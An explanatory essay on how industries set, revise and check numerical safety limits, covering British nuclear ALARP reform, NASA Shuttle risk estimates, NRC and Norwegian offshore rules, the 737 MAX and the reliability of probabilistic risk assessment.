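Suppose an accident at a plant would kill 50 people, and a new safety system would halve its yearly probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. Over 40 years, the system would prevent an average of 50 × 0.00005 × 40 = 0.1 deaths. At £2 million per life, this benefit is worth £200,000, ignoring interest. If the system costs £1 million, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the operator would have to install it under a disproportion factor of ten, which requires spending up to ten times the benefit, or £2 million.

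No statute sets the factor. According to the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the British nuclear industry in practice uses a factor of about ten for a plant at the upper boundary of tolerable risk and a factor of one for a plant at the lower boundary. The safety system above would therefore be compulsory at the first plant and optional at the second, even if it saved the same number of lives at both.

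### The 2025 review of British nuclear rules

The government commissioned the review to make nuclear projects faster and cheaper, and the economist John Fingleton led it. He and his colleagues concluded that ALARP sometimes worked as a "ratchet", with regulators and companies pursuing ever lower risks for negligible benefits. They blamed both regulators, who could be vague about what was good enough, and companies, which often found it easier to add a precaution than to argue.

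The main example is the radiation target for people living near a nuclear site. The standard assumption is that each sievert of radiation adds 5 per cent to a person's chance of fatal cancer, so the one-in-a-million lower boundary of tolerable risk corresponds to 0.02 millisieverts a year. The legal limit for the public is 1 millisievert a year. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08.

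Defenders of the target reply that inspectors use it only to decide when to stop asking for improvements. According to the review, however, both companies and regulators treat it as something to achieve. The comparison with natural radiation is weaker than it looks, since a one-in-a-million boundary is supposed to be far below the risks of ordinary life. The 2006 revision of the nuclear inspectors' handbook is better evidence for a ratchet, in which good performance leads to stricter targets. The regulator lowered several dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, although its estimates of the risk had barely changed.

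One of the review's case studies covers extra air filters on a proposed reactor, which reduced emissions by the equivalent of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If this means the limit for the public, each year of filtering reduces a person's chance of fatal cancer by about 5 in a billion. At £2 million per life, that reduction is worth a penny a year per person. Even if a million people got the full benefit for 60 years, the total would be £600,000.

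Arguments like this seem to be rare. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* found that a large majority of ALARP assessments were qualitative, with little analysis of costs. Companies that did push back could save a lot. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months on one programme by arguing for less demanding earthquake protection. But these are selected cases, and they don't show how much of a typical plant's cost comes from excessive caution.

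Fingleton's team made three recommendations about the tests themselves:

- The government, rather than regulators, should define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector. Risks at or below the lower boundary should count as ALARP unless there are strong reasons to the contrary.
- Regulators should review all their numerical targets against that definition and against international levels.
- Legislation should replace "gross disproportion" with a test of what is proportionate, which would also consider whether a precaution might prevent a desirable activity.

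The last of these responds to a disagreement among judges. In a Supreme Court judgment, Lord Mance called the phrase "gross disproportion" an "unjustified gloss on the statutory wording", and lawyers disagree about whether his comment is binding. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026) points out that replacing the test could affect every high-hazard industry under the same health and safety law.

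In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised to implement all the review's recommendations by the end of 2027, subject to parliamentary time. But its plans for these tests were more cautious than the review's. After a consultation, it would define "grossly disproportionate" in law instead of abolishing the term. An expert panel would clarify how the nuclear sector should apply the tolerability framework, but the government would keep the framework itself, the legal dose limits and the standard assumption about radiation and cancer.

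The panel was due to report by June 2026. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported an assessment by the think tank Centre for British Progress that the clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days late at the end of September. The nuclear regulator had already held its consultation on renaming and revising its figures, so the public commented on the new numbers before the government had said what they should represent. Ministers announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill in May with little detail. *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) reported that in late November they were still aiming to finish by the end of 2027.

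The government describes this as smarter regulation rather than deregulation. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex disagree, arguing in *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (Policy Brief, 2026) that the programme rests on assumption instead of evidence, downplays safety risks and denies any trade-offs. They have a point about trade-offs. Removing a precaution that does nothing doesn't reduce safety, but lowering the disproportion factor from 10 to 1 is meant to let operators refuse precautions that would save some lives.

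### A moral floor or the result of a calculation?

These disputes stem from a disagreement about what a safety number is for. It could be the minimum protection that people are owed whatever it costs, or the point where further protection stops being worth the money.

The argument for a floor is partly about fairness. A cost calculation adds up gains and losses across different people, so a company's savings can outweigh a neighbour's risk even if the neighbour gets nothing in return. Van Dantzig's formula also gives people weaker protection if the property around them is cheap. The residents of the small polder could reasonably object that their lives are worth as much as anyone else's.

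A floor is also harder to manipulate than a cost-benefit calculation. Halving the interest rate, doubling the damage to account for lives and applying a disproportion factor of ten would together make the accepted probability 40 times smaller, without any new facts about the hazard. The choice of inputs largely determines the answer, and Van Dantzig himself warned that part of the final decision was hidden in the selection of the constants.

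He also doubted that his method worked for the worst floods. Beyond some point, a country would not have enough resources left to recover the land, and the loss would jump by an amount he could not estimate. He was also unsure whether average losses were a good guide when a society faces only a few risks of that size. Both doubts would apply to cost-benefit limits for AI catastrophes.

However, money spent on meeting a safety floor for one risk is unavailable for others. The second Delta Commission's plan would have spent billions of euros on dikes in places where the money would have achieved relatively little. Refusing a hazardous project can also lead to deaths. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* estimates that a single reactor at Hinkley Point C, the nuclear station under construction in Somerset, could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas, which also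 harms people's health when burned. A strict limit on radiation deaths does not account for these climate and health benefits.

Van Dantzig noticed that the Dutch state spent very large sums per life on dangers that caught the public's attention, but refused small sums that could have saved many lives elsewhere. Putting an explicit value on a life at least lets people see this inconsistency and argue about it.

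In practice, both countries use a floor and a calculation together, which seems better than using either alone. The floor protects a few people from a very high risk that the calculation might allow, and the calculation directs spending above that level to where it does the most good. But the floors also depend partly on cost. Most employers could already meet Britain's limit for workers, and a nuclear plant may temporarily exceed its upper figure if no reasonably practicable remedy exists. A much stricter floor would override the calculation more often, and its supporters would have to explain why the money should not go to saving more lives elsewhere.

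## Why have industries dropped or revised their numbers?

Organisations have abandoned or changed their safety numbers for different reasons. NASA stopped calculating the risks of spaceflight because the results were discouraging. American nuclear regulators dropped a guideline that was stricter than the goals behind it, and Norwegian regulators came to doubt that fixed limits made oil platforms safer. Other numbers changed because they were expensive to meet or hindered government policy.

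### NASA and the discouraging forecast

During the Apollo programme, NASA tried *probabilistic risk assessment*, which calculates the probability of an accident from the probabilities of the failures that could lead to it. The analysis put the chance of success at less than 5 per cent. NASA's administrator felt that such numbers "could do irreparable harm", and the agency stopped producing them, relying instead on careful design and engineering judgment.

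The forecast was far too pessimistic. Apollo crews attempted seven Moon landings and completed six, and everyone who set out for the Moon came back. If each attempt had had a 5 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least six successes would have been about 1 in 10 million. The forecast may have been wrong partly because engineers fixed the weaknesses that worried them, after a fire that killed three astronauts on the ground in 1967 made NASA more aware of the danger. Either way, the administrator had some reason to doubt the number.

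NASA then designed the Space Shuttle, which flew from 1981 to 2011, without numerical risk analysis. People at the agency disagreed enormously about the risk. According to a news report on collectSPACE, a space history website, managers thought the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew was 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's director of shuttle operations, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* that NASA's estimate had been 1 in 10,000 before January 1986, when the Shuttle Challenger broke up after launch, killing all seven people aboard. A study for NASA immediately after the accident put the risk at 1 in 78.

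NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. The estimates imply very different numbers of losses over the programme's 135 flights:

| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| NASA before Challenger, according to O'Connor | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Engineers | 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
| Study after Challenger | 1 in 78 | 1.7 |
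| Actual record | 1 in 68 | 2 |

If the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 had been right, the chance of losing two or more Shuttles would have been about one in a million, so the two losses rule that estimate out. Two losses are too few to show whether 1 in 100 or 1 in 78 was the better estimate.

The early flights were even more dangerous than the engineers thought. NASA's *Shuttle Risk Progression* used 30 years of flight experience and an up-to-date risk model to recalculate the risk at earlier stages of the programme. collectSPACE reported the results as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which ended in the loss of Challenger. NASA completed the first 24 flights without a loss, but on those figures it had only about a 7 per cent chance of doing so. It may have been lucky, or the recalculation may be somewhat pessimistic.

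*NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, argues that the decision to abandon risk analysis was the ultimate cause of both Shuttle losses, because it led to an unnecessarily risky design. This seems too strong. By the paper's own account, a mistaken launch decision directly caused the Challenger disaster. The engineers also had a roughly correct estimate of the risk without a formal analysis, and the managers evidently didn't believe it. A detailed calculation might have been harder to dismiss, but NASA had already dismissed the one for Apollo.

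NASA eventually brought the numbers back. A later NASA policy document, which O'Connor signed as head of safety, calls for quantitative as well as qualitative risk assessment. NASA's *Risk and Reliability*, part of a study of how to return to the Moon, compared launchers by the probability of losing the crew and favoured a design that let the crew use the launcher with the lowest probability. Comparing launchers is easier than proving that one meets an absolute limit, because many of the errors affect the estimates for different launchers in the same way.

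NASA set a limit on the probability of losing the crew for the private capsules that replaced the Shuttle. Small meteoroids and orbital debris made the limit hard to meet, and NASA let the companies count operational measures towards it, such as inspecting a capsule for damage in orbit. The limit stayed the same, but companies no longer had to meet it through capsule design alone.

### A guideline stricter than its goal

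The NRC's 1986 guideline of less than one large release in a million reactor-years, by contrast, was too strict for its purpose. The policy also didn't define "large". In 1990 the NRC's commissioners asked the staff for a definition that depended only on the release, not the site. That December, the staff's paper, *Formulation of a Large Release Definition and Supporting Rationale* (Taylor, 1990), discussed two alternatives and recommended more work on a revised definition.

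Arithmetic shows why the staff could not find a definition of "large release" that matched the health goals. The goal for prompt deaths allows the average person within a mile of the plant a risk of 5 in 10 million a year. A large release that happens once in a million years reaches that limit only if it has a 50 per cent chance of killing that person. If "large" instead means a 1 per cent chance of killing that person, which would still be a terrible accident, the risk from such releases is 1 in 100 million a year, a fiftieth of what the goal allows.

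No definition can match the cancer goal of 2 in a million per year, because a release once in a million years would use only half of that allowance even if it gave everybody within 10 miles a fatal cancer.

In 1993 the staff recommended ending the search, and the commissioners agreed on 10 June, according to the NRC (1998). The staff's 1997 guideline for large early releases was ten times looser.

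The NRC could have defined a large release differently and accepted that the guideline was stricter than its health goals. Some countries define it as a release of more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, a radioactive substance that can force people to leave their homes for years. That definition covers harm to land and communities, which the American health goals leave out. The NRC had difficulty because it wanted the number to stand in for goals that measured something else.

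A related dispute arose over Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for new reactors of any type. The NRC developed it partly in response to a 2019 law. Until then, the health goals had been policy, and a plant did not need to prove it met them to get a licence. Early drafts of Part 53 would have made them a legal requirement.

If a plant's calculated risk is slightly above a goal, the regulator and the company can discuss what to do. If the goal had become a legal requirement, the regulator would have had to refuse the plant a licence, even if the uncertainty in the calculation was much larger than the excess. But developers of unusual reactors need some common measure of safety, and core damage frequency may mean little for a reactor whose fuel is already molten.

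In its 2024 proposal, the NRC wanted applicants to choose a "comprehensive risk metric", or a simpler substitute, and show that they complied with it. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance pointed out that even this was a departure, because the NRC had previously used such measures to inform its decisions, not as formal requirements. The proposal drew 158 comments. Some commenters complained that earlier drafts had been too rigid, and the NRC changed a provision on health objectives before finishing the rule, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*.

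Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* reports that the NRC published the final rule on 30 March 2026. Mondaq's legal analysis *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* explains that applicants propose both the risk measures and the levels they will meet. They must also provide "defence in depth", meaning several layers of protection in case one fails. But the rule keeps a fixed limit for accidents that the plant must be designed to withstand. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), the limit is a dose of 25 rem (250 millisieverts) over two hours near the plant. Because it limits the consequences of particular accidents, applying it doesn't require calculating how likely those accidents are.

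### Norway's offshore limits

Norway has let companies choose their own risk limits since 1991, and its experience suggests that they tend to choose limits that are easy to meet. Before that, the regulator set the limit. In 1980 the Alexander Kielland, a platform that housed offshore workers in the North Sea, capsized and killed 123 people. The following year, the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, then the safety regulator, introduced risk analysis for new platform designs. It let designers disregard any type of accident with a probability below 1 in 10,000 a year, according to *Bør Petroleumstilsynet endre sine krav til toleransegrenser for risiko?* (Vinnem, 2021), a consultant's report on whether Norway should change its limits.

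*The Application of Risk Assessment to Existing Installations* (Cox, 1990) describes the method, in which designers divided accidents into those that the platform had to survive without serious loss and the remaining extreme accidents, which it could not withstand. The total yearly probability of these extreme accidents had to stay below roughly 1 in 1,000, which allows ten types at 1 in 10,000 each.

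For example, suppose explosions strong enough to destroy the living quarters have a yearly probability of 1 in 2,000. The designers can't disregard them. They might build a stronger wall, so that only explosions with a yearly probability of 1 in 20,000 would break through, or move the living quarters further from the gas.

Cox compares two platforms to show how the 1981 guidelines affected design. Statfjord A, which predates them, has a roughly square, cluttered layout and conventional lifeboats. Gullfaks A, which came after them, is long, so the living quarters are far from the most hazardous areas. It also has straight, full-length escape routes, blast-resistant walls and free-fall lifeboats. Comparing two platforms can't show how much of the difference came from the number, from doing the analysis at all, or from the shock of the Kielland disaster. But the Directorate also thought the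 difference between platforms built before and after 1981 was very clear.

The Directorate nevertheless decided to change the system. *The Norwegian Regulations Concerning Risk Assessment and Their Implications in Emergency Planning* (Aarstad, 1990) gives its reasons. Companies could fake a risk analysis or treat it as "a mathematical game". Some had ordered one only to satisfy the authorities, with no intention of using it to make decisions. Isolated specialists did some of the analyses, in organisations that were not prepared to discuss safety across departments.

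The Directorate wanted companies to take responsibility for the whole process, including the limits. Its 1991 regulations required each operator to set its own safety objectives and acceptance criteria (upper limits on risk). Since every platform was different, the limits could vary between platforms and over a platform's lifetime. Aarstad conceded that letting companies define these limits might appear naive, but detailed regulations would still set minimum levels of safety, and companies would have to reduce the remaining risk as far as was reasonably practicable.

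The worry about naivety was largely justified. Vinnem found that by 2021 almost all companies used the same limits and had not changed them for more than 20 years, although accident statistics suggested that the actual risk had fallen nearly tenfold. If a limit is twice the actual risk and the risk then falls tenfold, the limit becomes 20 times the risk and no longer rules out anything a company is likely to build. Vatn also criticized the operators' limits in *A discussion of the acceptable risk problem*, writing that they were often "defined rather arbitrarily" and did not reflect real preferences.

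Some critics objected to risk limits as such, whoever set them. Aven and Vinnem (2005), in *On the use of risk acceptance criteria*, argued that limits encourage companies to concentrate on meeting the number rather than finding the best overall design. An analyst can adjust the assumptions if the calculated risk is slightly too high, and a company can stop looking for improvements if the risk is already low enough. Many people in the industry, however, thought that a risk analysis could not be meaningful without a limit to compare it with.

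Regulators saw that companies tended to stop once their calculations were within the limits (Heide, 2023, *Safety regulation in the oil and gas industry*). Heide's colleague Ersdal observed in *The regulation of the future without risk acceptance criteria?* that companies carried out many analyses to check limits they were clearly going to meet. Ersdal called this verification "trivial" and thought companies should use risk analysis to understand their platforms and compare alternatives.

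Ersdal also explained why operators would choose weak limits. An accident often harms society more than it harms the company, so the company has less reason to prevent it, and a weak limit never forces the company to spend money. This is mainly an argument against letting companies set the limits. A regulator could instead set stricter limits and keep tightening them as the industry improves, which is one of Ersdal's options. The British nuclear review criticized this kind of continual tightening, but the problem with Norway's offshore limits was that they were too weak.

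Another option is to drop the limits and rely on the duty to keep reducing risk, which Britain calls ALARP. Ersdal doubted this too, because the duty works only if somebody is motivated to look for improvements. In practice, companies often point to cost-benefit calculations instead. British offshore operators must document the improvements they rejected as well as the ones they adopted. Norway has no equivalent requirement, according to Vinnem, and the duty gets much less attention there.

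Vinnem therefore advised the regulator against abandoning limits, although he had helped make the case against them in 2005. Norwegian regulation compares risks with limits in so many places that dropping them would require a major rewrite. The industry was also changing, with new companies arriving, temporary tax breaks encouraging a rush of development plans before the end of 2022, and further pressure to cut costs. Vinnem preferred to extend the requirements or, failing that, to keep the existing principles but apply them better. He recommended testing small adjustments first and avoiding major changes before 2030.

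Ersdal suggests that the role of a limit should depend on how well people understand the risk. For a familiar type of platform in a familiar area, different teams of analysts will get the same result, so a regulator can require the solution that works. For a prototype with little data and unproven methods, the calculated probability is a poor guide, so it is better to emphasise caution and robust design. Numerical limits are most helpful between these extremes, but they still need to be combined with judgment.

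Part of the 1981 criterion survives. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *The Facilities Regulations* (2019) list five main safety functions for permanently manned platforms:

- preventing an accident from spreading and injuring people outside the immediate area
- keeping the main structure standing until everyone has left
- protecting the rooms needed to fight the accident
- protecting the platform's safe areas
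- keeping at least one escape route open from every area where there are people

The systems behind these main safety functions must withstand any accidental or environmental load with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 or more without the loss of a function. A "load" is a force or other stress on the structure, such as a fire, an explosion or a storm wave. Heide's summary applies the limit separately to each category of load. A platform with ten independent categories, each exactly at the limit, would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a main safety function each year, or 2.5 per cent over 25 years.

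Norway thus kept a fixed number for the strength of the platform, which engineers can design to, and let companies set the limits on risk to workers. It has not settled the argument about those limits. The regulator, now called Havtil, commissioned another study, *A practical approach to the use of risk acceptance criteria*, which compared four approaches ranging from more freedom for companies to more detailed requirements and found advantages and disadvantages in each.

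### Numbers that got in the way

Limits can also change because they obstruct something that people want to do. The US Federal Aviation Administration once set separate limits on the expected casualties from debris, toxic gases and blast in a commercial rocket launch. In 2016 it replaced them with one limit for all three hazards combined, which was much higher than any of the old limits but closer to their sum. A launch that endangers people mainly through debris can therefore have a higher risk than before. The agency argued that the calculations were too rough to justify the precision of the old limits. It also expected launch companies to need fewer waivers.

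The Netherlands loosened its limit on the risk of accidents that kill many people near chemical sites. From 2004, local authorities could exceed it if they justified the decision. In January 2024, the Environment and Planning Act replaced it with "attention areas" around hazardous sites, where authorities must consider how to protect people from fire, explosion or toxic gas. The separate limit on individual risk remained binding.

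Societal risk is especially hard to limit in a crowded country, because a new block of flats near a chemical plant raises it even if the plant doesn't change. A strict limit on societal risk therefore stops a town from building on valuable land, while a limit on individual risk rules out only the places closest to the hazard.

American radiation protection is the most openly political case. American standards, like the British ones, use the *linear no-threshold model*, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is harmless. American rules limit the dose and also require operators to keep it "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), a duty much like ALARP. In 2025, Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to reconsider these principles. The NRC responded with a proposed rule that it said would address the order and support national policy objectives.

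The NRC's proposal, published on 1 July 2026, would remove the ALARA wording but leave the dose limits unchanged, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). The NRC had only proposed the removal at the time, although the Washington Examiner's headline, *Nuclear regulators remove requirement*, suggested that the duty had already gone.

Removing the ALARA duty could matter even if every limit stays the same. Suppose a company could cheaply reduce a worker's dose from 10 to 5 millisieverts, and both doses are within the limit. At a risk of 5 per cent per sievert, the reduction lowers the worker's chance of fatal cancer by 1 in 4,000. The duty would require the company to make this reduction, which it would otherwise have much less reason to do.

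This combination is hard to justify scientifically. If small doses cause cancer in proportion to their size, reducing them below the limit still saves lives, and if they don't, the limits themselves may be too strict. Supporters could reply that the limits are a sensible precaution and that reducing doses further wastes money, as the British review argued. But that argument is about cost and doesn't depend on rejecting the linear model.

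The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has faced political pressure. President Trump wants to quadruple American nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050, and he removed the NRC's former chairman on Inauguration Day. The NRC is formally independent, as the Washington Examiner notes, though Republican appointees held three of its five seats.

### New evidence or pressure?

New evidence can change an estimate of the hazard or show that a number doesn't serve its purpose. Pressure changes how much risk the people in charge will allow, or how much they will spend to avoid it. The clearest examples of revision based on evidence are the Shuttle estimates, which rose after an accident and again when analysts had 30 years of flights to learn from. The large-release guideline is another example, because the NRC staff concluded after years of work that any definition would make it significantly stricter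 than the health goals.

NASA dropped its forecast during Apollo because of pressure, not because anyone had found an error, although the forecast was wrong. The administrator objected to the harm the number might do. The radiation proposal also seems to follow pressure more than evidence. It began with a presidential order, and it leaves in place the limits that new evidence about low doses would be most likely to change.

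Norway's 1991 reform was only partly based on evidence. The regulator had seen companies misuse risk analysis, which is evidence about how people respond to limits, though not about how dangerous platforms are. The reform let companies set their own limits, a freedom they had good reason to want, but the regulator had no evidence that they would set good ones.

For Part 53, rocket launches and Dutch chemical sites, it isn't clear whether technical problems or inconvenience mattered more. The NRC had technical reasons to keep the health goals out of Part 53, its licensing rule, but commenters also wanted less rigid rules. Rocket casualty estimates are rough, and waivers are a nuisance for launch companies. The Dutch limit was awkward to apply, and it also kept people from building on land they wanted to use.

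Companies also tend to challenge limits that are strict, because these cost them money. That gives them a reason to look for a limit's weaknesses and ask the regulator to fix them. They have no financial reason to challenge a limit that is too loose, which may be why Norway's went unchanged for more than 20 years.

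## How far can calculated accident probabilities be trusted?

A limit on the probability of an accident is only as good as the calculation used to check whether it is met. NASA's managers and engineers gave estimates of the probability of a Space Shuttle accident that differed by a factor of a thousand. The nuclear industry has the most experience with such calculations, and its reactors have run long enough to roughly check the results. The calculations are useful for finding a plant's weak points but much less reliable as a measure of its total risk.

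### How the calculation works

Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) explain in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* how their employer, the NRC, uses probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts start with an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and list the safety systems that should respond. They then trace each combination of successes and failures to its outcome in a branching diagram called an event tree. For each safety system, they draw a second diagram, called a fault tree, which traces the system's failure back to the pump failures, valve failures and human errors that could cause it.

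Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses its outside electricity supply once every 10 years on average. Emergency generators should then start. If they fail, a steam-driven pump that needs no electricity should cool the core. Each system fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. The event tree has three paths:

| Generators | Pump | Outcome | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Not needed | Core safe | About 1 in 10 |
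| Fail | Works | Core safe | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Fail | Fails | Core damage | 1 in 10 million |

A real assessment has thousands of paths. As the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* explains, analysts add up the frequencies of those that end in core damage. The total is typically a figure such as 3.8 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

The last row of the table multiplies the two failure rates together, which is correct only if the systems fail independently. Suppose that one in ten of each system's failures comes from a cause that disables both, such as a maintenance crew making the same mistake twice. Each system still fails once in 1,000 times, so its own record looks the same. But the chance that both fail together rises from 1 in a million to about 1 in 10,000. This raises the core damage frequency a hundredfold, from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 100,000 a year.

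Analysts have known about shared causes of failure since the 1975 study of American reactor risks, but they still have to think of each one. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, a tsunami flooded backup power equipment at several reactors, and three cores melted. Critics later complained that risk assessments had not predicted this kind of accident. Siu and colleagues reply that an assessment describes possible accidents and their likelihood, and does not forecast which will come next. That is fair, but the calculated total still omits any accident path missing from the event tree, however likely that path is.

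### What the accident record suggests

By the end of 2024, the world's power reactors had accumulated 20,163 reactor-years of operation, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2025). About 415 reactors are now running, according to the German nuclear safety organisation GRS, so the total will be about 21,000 by the end of 2026. If every reactor had exactly met the American goal of a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per reactor-year, the expected number of core damage accidents over that time would be 2.1.

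The actual number depends on what counts. Siu and colleagues compare several published counts, which give the following rates when divided into 21,000 reactor-years:

| Accidents counted | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 1 in 7,000 |
| The same, plus Fermi 1, with Fukushima's three reactors counted separately | 6 | 1 in 3,500 |
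| The same, plus five other accidents, mostly at early reactors | 11 | 1 in 1,900 |

All three rates are higher than 1 in 10,000, but the first could easily be due to chance. With 2.1 accidents expected, the chance of three or more is about 35 per cent. The chance of six or more would be only about 2 per cent if the accidents were independent, but Fukushima's three were not. It makes sense to count all three Fukushima accidents when calculating the average rate of damage per reactor, but because they had the same cause, they are closer to one accident as evidence about whether reactors meet the goal.

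Siu and colleagues object to pooling data from the world's reactors at all. Dividing total accidents by total reactor-years assumes that every reactor carries the same risk and that this risk has stayed the same for decades. Chernobyl's design was very different from American ones, and Fermi 1 was an early sodium-cooled reactor. Even among American boiling water reactors, the calculated core damage frequency ranges from about 4 to 80 in a million. Operators have also made many improvements since Three Mile Island. The old accidents may therefore be a poor guide to the risk at a plant running today.

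These are good reasons not to use the world average for a particular plant, but they can be taken too far. Every accident happens at a plant with some peculiarity, and engineers usually fix the fault afterwards, so an analyst who excluded every accident on those grounds would have none left to estimate from. The world average also includes accidents with causes that analysts failed to imagine. Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap between the accident record and the calculations should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods.

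American water-cooled reactors make a fairer comparison. They had one core damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. Siu and colleagues estimate from this that the true rate is probably between 1 and 80 in 100,000 per reactor-year. The average risk calculated for American plants, about 5 in 100,000, is within this range, but so is a risk ten times higher, and a single accident is not enough evidence to distinguish between them.

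The record is even less help for new designs. Their calculated core damage frequencies are as low as 1 in 25 million per reactor-year. A fleet of 400 such reactors would take 62,500 years to accumulate 25 million reactor-years.

Calculated accident probabilities have wide uncertainties. In most of the full studies that reported a range, the upper end was nearly ten times the lower end, or more. These ranges usually cover only uncertainty about inputs, such as how often a pump fails, and leave out possible errors in the model and hazards outside its scope, such as sabotage or ageing equipment.

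To compare an uncertain estimate with a limit, a regulator has to choose one number from the range of possible values. Siu and colleagues give the example of a plant whose core damage frequency has a 5 per cent chance of being below 1 in a million and a 5 per cent chance of being above 1 in 10,000. The middle estimate is 1 in 100,000, but the average is about 1 in 37,000 because a few very high possible values raise it. The NRC uses the average, which takes some account of the uncertainty. With a limit of 1 in 50,000, the plant would pass on the middle estimate but fail on the average.

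### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has far more experience to draw on than nuclear power, but its calculations can still go wrong when they depend on how people will behave. The 737 MAX, a new version of a 1960s airliner, had larger engines that tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down again. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS could force the nose down repeatedly.

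Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", the second-mildest of the four categories in the FAA's guidance. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, America's transport accident investigator, attributes this to Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor failure, which would also shake the captain's control column and trigger airspeed and altitude warnings.

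The probability limit for a major failure is 10,000 times looser than for a catastrophic one, and the ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, so a wrong assumption about how pilots would respond could matter a great deal. Boeing had some evidence that its assumption was wrong. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator test in which one of Boeing's own pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond, where FAA guidance assumed four, and considered the result "catastrophic". The staff found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test.

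On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November reminding pilots how to respond, and completed a risk analysis on 3 December, FlightGlobal reported. The analysts estimated that even with the directive in force, an assumed fleet of 4,800 aircraft could have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its 30-year life unless the MCAS software was fixed. This is about one crash every two years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which it expected by July 2019.

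The risk over those few months looked much smaller than the lifetime total. If 4,800 aircraft each flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would be about one per 9,600 aircraft-years. The fleet had only 387 aircraft by March 2019. At that size, the chance of a crash in the eight months from December to July would be just under 3 per cent. That is still high for a known fault that could kill everyone aboard, but it may help explain why the FAA thought it could wait.

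The estimate also assumed that only 1 in 100 pilots would fail to respond correctly. If 1 in 10 failed, the chance of a crash before the fix would be about 24 per cent. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar sensor failure, killing all 157 people aboard. A different Lion Air crew had faced the same fault on the flight before the first crash and landed safely, so two of the three crews known to have faced it crashed. If each crew had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of at least two failures in three would be about 1 in 3,400. Other crews might have dealt with the same fault without attracting attention, but 1 in 100 still looks far too optimistic.

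The FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, later defended the decision in Congress by saying the agency had believed the emergency directive would be enough, according to Aerospace America. A draft FAA review in February 2019 had found that Boeing complied with the rules on MCAS. A National Academies panel later made 13 recommendations for improving the FAA's risk method, although the agency declined to discuss the MAX analysis with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. Better methods would help, but the FAA already had an alarming estimate before the second crash and chose to accept the risk.

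### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Very small probabilities have a more general problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The overall probability of the catastrophe is then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

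The first term is the calculated probability multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) to the overall probability. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Making the original calculation more precise, or reducing its answer to one in a trillion, would barely change the total.

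The chance that a risk calculation is flawed is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. The flaw can be in the underlying theory, the model built from it or the arithmetic. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Safety analysts may well be more careful than the average medical researcher, but a flaw rate of one in a billion is hardly credible.

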